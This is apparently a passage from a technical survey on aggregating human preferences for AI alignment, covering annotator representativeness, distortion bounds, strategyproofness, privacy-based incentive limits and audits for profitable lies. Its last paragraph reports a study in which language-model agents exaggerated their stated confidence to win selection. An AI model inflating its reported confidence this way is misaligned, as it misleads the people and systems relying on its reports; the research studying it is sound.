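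The tests used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and changed the group shares, the prompts, or the shares, prompts and preferences together. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | Group shares changed | Prompts changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Group protection only | 76.8% | 78.3% | 76.1% |
| Prompt protection only | 80.4% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
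| Full method | 81.7% | 82.6% | 79.9% |

Protecting against changes in group shares did little on its own, even when the shares were what changed. Most of the improvement came from altering the prompts during training. The groups were six clusters of similar texts, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect people who want different things.

### Inferring shares from the comparisons

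In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kihyun Kim and three colleagues work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons, without knowing who gave them. They define a group as everyone with the same favorite response. Everyone whose favorite is $y_i$ prefers it to each alternative, so the group's share $w_i$ can't exceed the share of people who prefer $y_i$ to its strongest rival:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

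The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its upper limit, $\pi(y_i) = u_i/\sum_j u_j$, which guarantees every group's favorite at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of that group's proportional share. Suppose 40 percent of annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, 35 percent in the order Y, Z, X, and 25 percent in the order Z, Y, X.

| Response | True share who like it best | Upper limit | Probability in the policy |
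|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Y | 35% | 60% | 48% |
| Z | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The limits add up to 1.25, so every favorite gets at least 80 percent of its proportional share. In general, with $M$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every favorite more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

Suppose the third group lies about its lower choices and claims to rank X above Y. Y's upper limit then falls to 35 percent, and Z's probability rises from 20 to 25 percent. The researchers prove that a group's favorite can never get a probability above

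$$\frac{u_k}{u_k+1-w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1+w_k}{2},$$

and here the first expression is exactly 25 percent. The lie also makes X, the group's least favorite, more likely and Y less likely. With Z worth 1 and X worth 0, it pays only if Y is worth less than about 0.38. The second expression is much weaker, since it would let a group with 1 percent of annotators raise its favorite to just over one half.

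A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The most proportional version of the method gave every group's favorite at least 49 percent of its proportional share, whereas RLHF gave some favorites zero probability. RLHF's choice won 78 percent of comparisons with a random film, compared with 60 percent for the most proportional version. When one group manipulated its reports, its favorite's probability rose by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.0009 under a version of the method that leans slightly toward popular films.

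With a 3-billion-parameter language model and invented color preferences, the guaranteed share was only 9 percent, compared with zero for DPO, and the win rate fell from 86 to 62 percent. When GPT-4.1 simulated annotators with different levels of expertise on instructions, the two methods differed by at most about one percentage point on both measures.

The population here is the pool of annotators. In the example with groups A and B, the method would correctly infer that 70 percent of annotators favor the behavior, and the model would show it 70 percent of the time. The annotators' comparisons can't show that only half of the users favor it.

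### Weights that people can influence

Reweighting annotators to match the population need not affect incentives. Pooled training with error-free labels stays strategyproof under any weights fixed in advance, and so do random dictatorships. The developer can therefore take the weights from a census, provided it can verify which group each annotator belongs to.

If annotators declare their own group, they have a reason to lie. Suppose 100 annotators are split between groups A and B, 70 to 30, and the developer reweights the declared groups to 50 and 50. Eight members of A claim to belong to B but label as before. The declared B group now has 38 members, whose average value for the behavior is $(8 - 45)/38 = -0.97$ instead of $-1.5$. The reweighted total rises from $-0.25$ to $+0.01$, so the developer accepts the behavior. If 20 members of A lied, the declared groups would match the census,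 and the developer would see no need to reweight.

Groups can also lie about their size if the weights depend on it, which VCG charges deter only when the provider can verify identities.

Worst-group rules reward people for appearing worse off than they are, as Ana's lie under MaxMin-RLHF showed. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so the developer has to choose a baseline. If the developer measures how far each group falls short of its favorite outcome, accepting the behavior leaves B 1.5 short and rejecting it leaves A 1 short, so the rule rejects it. Group A can reverse the decision by claiming that the behavior is worth 2. When an algorithm infers the groups from labels, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a few annotators who coordinate might be able to form their own group and receive the rule's full protection.

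### How much welfare comparisons can miss

Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't ensure high average welfare. If 55 percent of users belong to A, a majority vote accepts the behavior although it lowers average welfare by 0.125. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large such losses can get. It defines distortion as the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that training can lose half of the achievable average utility.

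In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities $\sigma(\beta(u-v))$. A higher $\beta$ makes choices more consistent. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for every number of responses, even with unlimited data. This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5.0 for $\beta=10$.

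The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose 1 percent of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 99 percent value that response at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. With $\beta=5$, the labels split evenly on every pair, so they don't distinguish the response the minority prefers. But its average utility is 0.010, about 2.5 times that of any other. A method that sees only these labels has to guess, and if there are many responses, it will almost certainly miss the best one.

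One method achieves this limit exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. It therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the welfare-maximizing policy $\pi^*$. Gölz and colleagues show that for any utilities $u$ and $v$,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

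Averaging over users and responses turns $u$ into the welfare of the NLHF policy and $v$ into that of $\pi^*$. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the welfare of $\pi^*$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of NLHF. This factor equals the lower limit. For RLHF without a penalty, the best upper bound the paper proves is the square of this factor, which is 6.4 for $\beta=5$.

A developer who collects several comparisons from each person and records who gave them might do better than the lower limit, because each person's pattern of answers carries extra information. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover the ranking of responses by average utility, but the lower limit implies that no method can do this for every population when each user gives only one comparison.

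NLHF's guarantee covers the average over everyone, so a particular group can still be badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) obtains the same limit for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, by letting the model respond differently to users from different groups. The benchmark for each group is its welfare under the best single policy for that group. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled users in the group, so a guarantee for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population requires sampling 100 times as many users as a guarantee for the whole population. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

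This can also avoid the problem of wrong population shares. No single policy can give a group more than the group's own best policy would. If the groups don't overlap, a guarantee for each group therefore holds for any mixture of them, so the developer doesn't need to know the shares. The annotators in each group must still resemble its other members, and the model must have access to each user's group. In the opening example, the model would add the warning only for members of A.

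### When training questions differ from real ones

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose the health warning raises welfare by 1 on medical questions and lowers it by 1.5 on questions about recipes. If 70 percent of the training prompts are medical but only half of real ones are, the developer again accepts a behavior that lowers average welfare by 0.25, even if every annotator is typical of the users.

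Developers are better placed to correct this error, because they can count the kinds of questions that users ask. Weighting each training query by its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in training also makes pooled training with error-free labels strategyproof again, because the equation that Wojtowicz and colleagues use in their proof then holds for the real queries. But usage records describe only current users, and no weight can make up for a kind of question that never appears in training.

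RLHF's distortion also depends on which responses annotators compare. Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when annotators mostly compare responses that the trained model rarely gives. Suppose an expert wrote response $c$, and the model can produce only $a$ or $b$. With $\beta = 10$, 999 users in 1,000 value $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while the last user values only $b$, at 1. Annotators almost always compare $a$ or $b$ with $c$. Against $c$, $b$ wins 0.10 percent of the time, because of the one user who values it, and $a$ wins only 0.06 percent. RLHF therefore gives $b$ the higher reward, although $b$ has an average utility of 0.001 and $a$ has 0.1. In direct comparisons, $a$ would beat $b$ 73 percent of the time. NLHF uses those direct comparisons, so its guarantee holds for any distribution of pairs as long as every pair sometimes appears.

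### Missing answers and missing people

Even a representative panel of annotators can't choose an answer it isn't shown. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries to choose between responses that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the models' English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

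When a model generated four candidate answers in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Standard training methods couldn't learn a preference for such answers from PRISM's original responses, even though its annotators were varied. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent, and training on the resulting comparisons worked much better. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment.

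Reweighting cannot correct for a group with no annotators, because the group would need an infinite weight. Giving its weight to the most similar group assumes that the two want the same things. Suppose a tenth of users speak a language that none of the annotators speak, while the other users split 70 to 30 between A and B. Those other users contribute $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ to the behavior's average value per user. If each person in the missing tenth loses more than 2.25, the developer should reject the behavior, but it cannot tell from the labels it has collected whether they do.

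## How much an approximate incentive guarantee is worth

Even representative annotators can lie, and most rules that work with estimated tastes guarantee only that an annotator gains at most some amount $\varepsilon$ by lying. Four rules have an explicit limit on this gain: VCG charges based on inexact reward models (Sun and colleagues), medians of estimated tastes (Kleine Buening and colleagues), VCG payments based on learned costs (Landolt and colleagues), and peer prediction in large pools (Qiu and colleagues).

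| Rule | Limit on the gain from lying | Units | What shrinks it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges with inexact reward models | $2w_i$ times the largest reward error | The group's total reward, on the same scale as money | More accurate reward models, smaller groups | The error limit holds for every response; training finds the best model |
| Medians of estimated tastes | $\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$ | The annotator's own expected reward | More comparisons per person, better coverage, fewer features | Linear rewards, Bradley-Terry noise, box-shaped outcomes and confidence sets |
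| Payments with learned costs | Of order $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$ | Money | More comparisons per person, fewer features | Linear costs, Bradley-Terry noise of known size, $K > d(d+1)/2$ |
| Peer prediction in large pools | Roughly one over the pool size | Logarithmic score | More experts and participants | Everyone's prior comes from the same population; the others are honest |

A gain of 0.1 means something different in each row. With Sun and colleagues' charges, it is a tenth of what one person gets from a favorite response, if the maximum reward is 1. In peer prediction, it is a number of points unrelated to how the trained model behaves. In the project where one response in ten is harmful and annotators are 80 percent accurate, an honest annotator's logarithmic score averages 0.013 per pair of answers, while someone who labels without reading scores 0. A tolerance of 0.1 would be more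 than seven times the reward for honest work.

The limits also cover different kinds of lying. Landolt and colleagues allow any pattern of answers, including one that changes as the questions go on. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only annotators who label as someone with different preferences would, including the noise in that person's labels. They exclude annotators who look at their own honest labels and then flip some, because allowing this would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting one's own mistakes.

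Sun and colleagues suggest comparing their limit on what a group can gain by lying with the effort of working out the best lie. If the effort outweighs the gain, the group will tend to be honest. This is reasonable for a hospital that would have to redesign its reward model, but less so for an annotator who can exaggerate without any calculation by always naming their favorite.

### Plausible sizes

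For the median rule, the main quantity is $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per person. To judge its size, suppose taste and feature vectors have length at most 1. Utilities then lie between $-1$ and 1, so nobody can gain more than 2 by lying.

The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$, which multiplies this quantity, also grows with $d$. If the achievable outcomes form a cube whose corners are at distance 1 from the origin, $\kappa_i$ is at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, however well the developer chooses the pairs. The product is then at least $d/(2\sqrt n)$, which grows with $d$ and shrinks with $n$ at the same rates as Landolt and colleagues' limit.

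| Features | Comparisons per person | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | With the smallest possible $\kappa_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 6.4 | 205 |

Ten features and 1,000 comparisons give a useful limit of about 8 percent of the possible range, ignoring the unstated constant. With 15 features, the number Wojtowicz and colleagues used for Community Alignment, and 100 comparisons, the limit is already more than a third of the range. The last row uses the width of Llama-2 7B's final layer, and its limit is far above anything a lie could gain. Reducing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to 0.1 there would take 409,600 comparisons from each person. Landolt and colleagues' theorem would require about 8.4 million before it gave any guarantee.

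These limits hold with probability $1-\delta$, and in the remaining cases the gain could be as large as the full range. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a range of 2, those cases can add 0.1 to the average gain, as much as the estimation error adds in the best row.

If the limit is above the range, the theorem can't rule out that an annotator gains by lying, but it doesn't show that one does. With 400 comparisons, the annotator who exaggerated to guard against a wrong estimate gained less than 0.01.

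### When one report rarely matters

Another argument for honesty, which needs no reward model, is that one person's report seldom changes the outcome in a large pool. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) defines a property based on this idea. Suppose the other participants' reports are independent draws from a distribution $m$ that gives every type some chance of appearing. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such $m$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, no participant can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by lying once the pool is big enough.

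This is stronger than approximate Bayesian IC, which considers only one distribution, because participants' beliefs about $m$ can be wrong without giving them a reason to lie. It is weaker than approximate DSIC because it averages over the others' reports. Suppose 1,000 people vote between two models and one more person is about to vote. If each of the 1,000 is equally likely to favor either model, the chance of a tie is about 2.5 percent, and it halves when the pool quadruples. If they favor one model by 60 to 40 on average, the chance is less than one in a billion. But a tie is possible in any pool of even size, and a person who knew of one would know that their vote decides the result.

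Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if it is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another participant's outcome to their own. The largest possible gain from misreporting then shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$. A shared model is automatically envy-free because everyone gets the same model. Almost any training rule without payments is therefore strategy-proof in the large, including one that always picks the response with the highest Borda score, so the property is a poor guide to choosing among such rules. In the limit, no single report affects the model, so an honest report is optimal only because every other report is equally good.

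The property is more informative about payments, which differ from person to person. Paying annotators for agreement lacks it in a pool of any size. When harmful responses are rare, Ana does better by not labeling a harmful one "harmful", even if she has no effect on how often others use that label. Azevedo and Budish draw the same distinction between auctions. A bidder too small to affect prices still gains by bidding low if winners pay their own bids, but not if all winners pay the same market-clearing price.

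How large the pool must be depends on the setting, and Azevedo and Budish warn that convergence is often slow. The relevant number may also be much smaller than the total number of annotators. If three people label each pair and the reward model learns each pair nearly separately, the relevant number is three. Independence among annotators is also doubtful when they share a forum or follow the same campaign.

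*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) also objects that guarantees of this kind limit each person's gain separately and assume that people will settle for a nearly optimal report. If each of 10,000 annotators has a 1 percent chance of being able to gain by misreporting, about 100 of them will be able to. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which honesty is very likely to be a dominant strategy for everyone at once.

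### Limiting each report's effect by design

A developer can also guarantee that no report matters much, whatever the others say. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people's data, requires that changing one person's report multiply the probability of any outcome $y$ by at most $e^{\alpha}$:

$$\Pr[M(t)=y] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M(t')=y] \quad \text{whenever } t \text{ and } t' \text{ differ in one report.}$$

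McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that this also limits the incentive to lie. If we multiply both sides by a person's utility from $y$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and add up over all outcomes, we find that expected utility after a lie is at most $e^{\alpha}$ times expected utility after an honest report. The gain from lying is therefore at most $e^{\alpha}-1$, or about 10.5 percent of the maximum utility when $\alpha = 0.1$. The argument works for any utility function and doesn't depend on a model of how people choose.

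McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The closed-form policy from training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty has the same form, apart from the reference model. If $n$ people report rewards between 0 and 1 and the developer trains on the average, one report can change the odds only by a limited factor, and the policy satisfies the definition with $\alpha = 2/(n\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, 200 people are enough for $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1,000 people give 0.02. This result applies when people report rewards directly; fitting a reward model to pooled labels doesn't limit one person's effect in this way unless the developer adds a limit.

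A smaller $\alpha$ makes the outcome more random. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) bounds the loss in average utility when people are honest. With ten possible responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponential mechanism's average utility is within 0.25 of the best possible for 1,000 people and within 0.034 for 10,000.

Their main objection to using privacy this way is that it makes every report nearly optimal, so a person has as little reason to tell the truth as to lie. Lying can even be a dominant strategy. Suppose a seller uses buyers' reports to choose between a low and a high price. Every buyer does best to claim a low value, since that can only make the low price more likely. Each claim has a tiny effect, but if everyone makes it, the seller charges the low price to people who would have paid the high one.

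Nissim and colleagues discourage lying by adding a small chance that it will hurt the liar. With probability $q$, the mechanism chooses an outcome at random and then holds each person to their reported preference. In their example, a government has to choose two of three retraining programs. It usually favors the pair with the highest reported welfare, but occasionally it picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. If a lie reduces the liar's utility by an average of $c$ when the pair is random, honesty is strictly best as long as $qc \ge 2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the government would have to pick the pair at random one time in five. As the population size $n$ grows, both $\alpha$ and $q$ can be smaller, and the total loss shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

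An AI developer could copy this only if its annotators also use the model. It might occasionally pick two models at random and give each annotator the one their labels favor. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that the combined mechanism is no longer differentially private. People who mind revealing their opinions may therefore still prefer to lie, because honesty gains them little or nothing. Annotators who label answers about religion or politics could well feel that way.

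### Starting from an estimated distribution

When a payment rule relies on an estimate of annotators' beliefs, honest reporting is approximately optimal if the estimate is close enough. Suppose the rule is exactly Bayesian IC under the designer's estimate, and utilities vary by at most $U$. If the total variation distance between the estimate and an annotator's actual belief is $\tau$, switching from one to the other changes the expected utility of any report by at most $U\tau$. As with inexact reward models, the annotator can then gain at most twice that, $2U\tau$, by lying.

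When Ana believed that Ben's value was between 0 and 5 and the designer assumed 0 to 10, the distance between their beliefs was 0.5. Only Ana's chance of winning depended on Ben, and winning was worth 1 to her, so the limit on her gain was 1, while her actual gain was 0.05. The limit is crude, but it explains why a small error can be harmless even where Lopomo and colleagues show that it destroys an exact guarantee.

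Brustle and colleagues prove results of this kind for auctions of several items. They also use a less strict measure, the Prokhorov distance, which treats two distributions as close if most of the probability in one can be matched to the other by small changes in value. Adding a cent to everybody's value can make the total variation distance as large as 1, but it barely changes the Prokhorov distance. Their limits grow with the number of bidders because errors accumulate. If a payment depends on 99 other annotators and the estimate for each is off by 0.01, the distance for all 99 together can reach 0.63, which makes the limit of $2U\tau$ larger than any possible gain. A payment that depends on one randomly chosen peer avoids this problem.

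More data helps only if annotators have correct beliefs about the population. With 1,000 observations of a label that takes ten values, the estimate's average distance from the true distribution is at most about 0.05, so someone with correct beliefs could typically gain no more than about a tenth of the range. But if Ana wrongly thinks that nearly everyone shares her taste, even a perfect estimate of the true distribution will be far from what she believes.

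Azevedo and Budish show how a large mechanism can work without an advance estimate. People report their types, and the mechanism calculates the distribution of those reports and plays the original game for each person, using the equilibrium strategy for that distribution. This new mechanism is strategy-proof in the large and gives the same outcomes as the original game in the limit, provided that small changes in the distribution don't cause large changes in outcomes.

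This works because honest reports reveal the whole distribution, whereas a seller who posts one price learns only how many buyers will pay it. In *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026), such a price can persist if it earns more than nearby prices, even when a distant price would earn more, because the sales data never contradict the belief that supports it.

### Small gains, large lies

An $\varepsilon$ guarantee limits how much people can gain by lying, but they may still tell very large lies for a small gain. Under the median rule with accurate estimates, only the sign of a taste matters, so someone with a taste of 0.1 can report 1 without being worse off.

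Some payment rules keep reports close to the truth because the penalty grows with the size of the lie. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* for a scheme in which language-model agents report their confidence. If an agent's expected payoff is within $\delta$ of the best it could get, its report is within $\sqrt{\delta/(\eta c_S)}$ of its true belief, where $\eta$ is the weight on accuracy and $c_S$ measures how sharply the scoring rule penalizes errors. With a squared-error score and $\eta = 1$, an expected payoff 0.01 below the maximum allows a report to be off by up to 0.1. Because of the square root, making the largest permitted misreport ten times smaller requires $\delta$ to be 100 times smaller.

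The damage can be much larger than the gain, because many people can tell the same lie. Suppose 600 people value response A over B by 0.1, and 400 value B over A by 0.9, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. The developer trains on the average reported reward, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and equal reference odds.

| Reports | Chance of A | Average welfare, compared with always giving B |
|---|---|---|
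| Honest | 5% | −0.01 |
| Everyone claims a gap of 1 | 88% | −0.26 |

If everyone else reports honestly, a person gains only about 0.00004 by exaggerating. Exaggerating helps each person whatever the others do, but if everyone does it, average welfare falls by 0.25, about 6,000 times the individual gain. The privacy argument applies here with $\alpha = 0.02$, and its limit of 2 percent per person is correct, but it does not limit the effect of 1,000 reports changing together.

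Privacy gives some protection against small coalitions. If $k$ people coordinate, their effects multiply, so each can gain at most $e^{k\alpha}-1$ times the maximum utility. With $\alpha = 0.02$, each of five allies can gain at most 10.5 percent of the maximum utility, but for 35 or more the limit exceeds 100 percent. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes that dominant-strategy mechanisms generally offer no protection against collusion. For example, allied groups can exploit VCG charges.

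Repetition weakens the guarantee in a similar way. If the developer runs two private mechanisms on the same people's reports, the values of $\alpha$ add up. Ten rounds with $\alpha = 0.02$ each allow a gain of up to 22 percent, compared with 2 percent for one round.

Landolt and colleagues analyze a repeated setting with learned costs. Their planner alternates between asking questions and using the estimates, and each period of use is longer than the last. During questioning, allocations and payments don't depend on the answers, so a person can gain from a lie only later. After $T$ rounds, a person's total gain from lying is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Eight times as many rounds therefore allow four times the total gain, but only half the gain per round. Someone who has to work out a lie only once will weigh that effort against the total gain, so a longer project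 can make lying more tempting even though the possible gain per round falls.

### Searching for profitable lies

When theory gives no useful limit on how much an annotator can gain by lying, a developer can search for lies that raise an annotator's utility. The developer picks a set of plausible annotators with known tastes, simulates their honest labels, and trains a model. The developer then changes one annotator's labels, trains again, and measures the change in that annotator's true utility. Repeating this for many annotators, many lies and many patterns of the other annotators' labels gives an estimate of the largest gain. Retraining a large model for every lie would take too much compute, so the developer needs a shortcut, such as averaging trained models, as Sun and colleagues did.

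The audits so far have been narrow. Sun and colleagues tried only two kinds of lies. Landolt and colleagues tried four, which shifted all of a consumer's cost parameters up or down by 0.1 or 0.2.

A profitable lie proves that $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as its gain, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small. Under Borda count, Ana made her favorite response win by falsely labeling two pairs that didn't include it. An auditor who tested only changes to labels involving her favorite would have concluded that she had no reason to lie.

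A lie can also appear to gain by chance, because training and labels are noisy. If an auditor tests 1,000 lies that gain nothing, and the standard error of each measurement is 0.01, the best of them will appear to gain about 0.03. The auditor should therefore retest the best one with new random seeds before treating its gain as real.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019), show how to turn a search for profitable misreports into an upper limit on the gain from misreporting. They sample types from the population and measure the largest average gain over a finite set of true types and misreports. They then prove that no pair outside the set can do much better, by showing that the utility functions aren't too complicated between the tested points. They do this for several kinds of auctions, including first-price and uniform-price auctions.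 A language model's training run has no comparable proof, so a search there gives only a lower limit on what a determined annotator could gain.

### What people do in practice

No published field study seems to have found annotators distorting their labels to steer a model. Azevedo and Budish review the best field evidence, which comes from other settings. In government bond auctions where winners pay their own bids, bidders shade their bids considerably below what the bonds are worth to them. Where all winners pay the same price, researchers found negligible shading with as few as 13 bidders. Under Boston's old system of school choice, some parents improved their children's chances by ranking a less popular school high. Others used their top choices on schools their children had almost no chance of getting into, and some of those children got into none of the schools listed.

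At Harvard Business School, students misreported which courses they wanted, often in ways that didn't help them. Average outcomes were worse than if everyone had reported honestly or lied skillfully. In all of these cases with serious misreporting, people could gain by lying even when one person's report couldn't affect the overall result.

Even exact guarantees don't ensure honesty. In the US system that matches new doctors to hospitals, honesty is a dominant strategy for the doctors, yet some said in a survey that they had misstated their preferences, partly because they misunderstood the rules. Wharton, a business school, adopted a course system in 2013 that is strategy-proof only in the large. It trained its students to be honest, telling them in slides that one student among 1,600 can't influence the prices.

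It is unclear how far this evidence carries over to annotators. A school place or a course matters a lot to the person who gets it, while most annotators have a much smaller stake in a shared model. The evidence is probably a better guide to how annotators respond to pay and ratings.

Language models that report to other models have shown the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. When a higher report made selection more likely, average confidence rose by 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 96 percent of the agents that could cross the selection threshold by exaggerating did so. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced the increase to 0.07, but 52 percent still crossed. A slight exaggeration that crosses the threshold earns the full benefit of selection and incurs almost no accuracy penalty.
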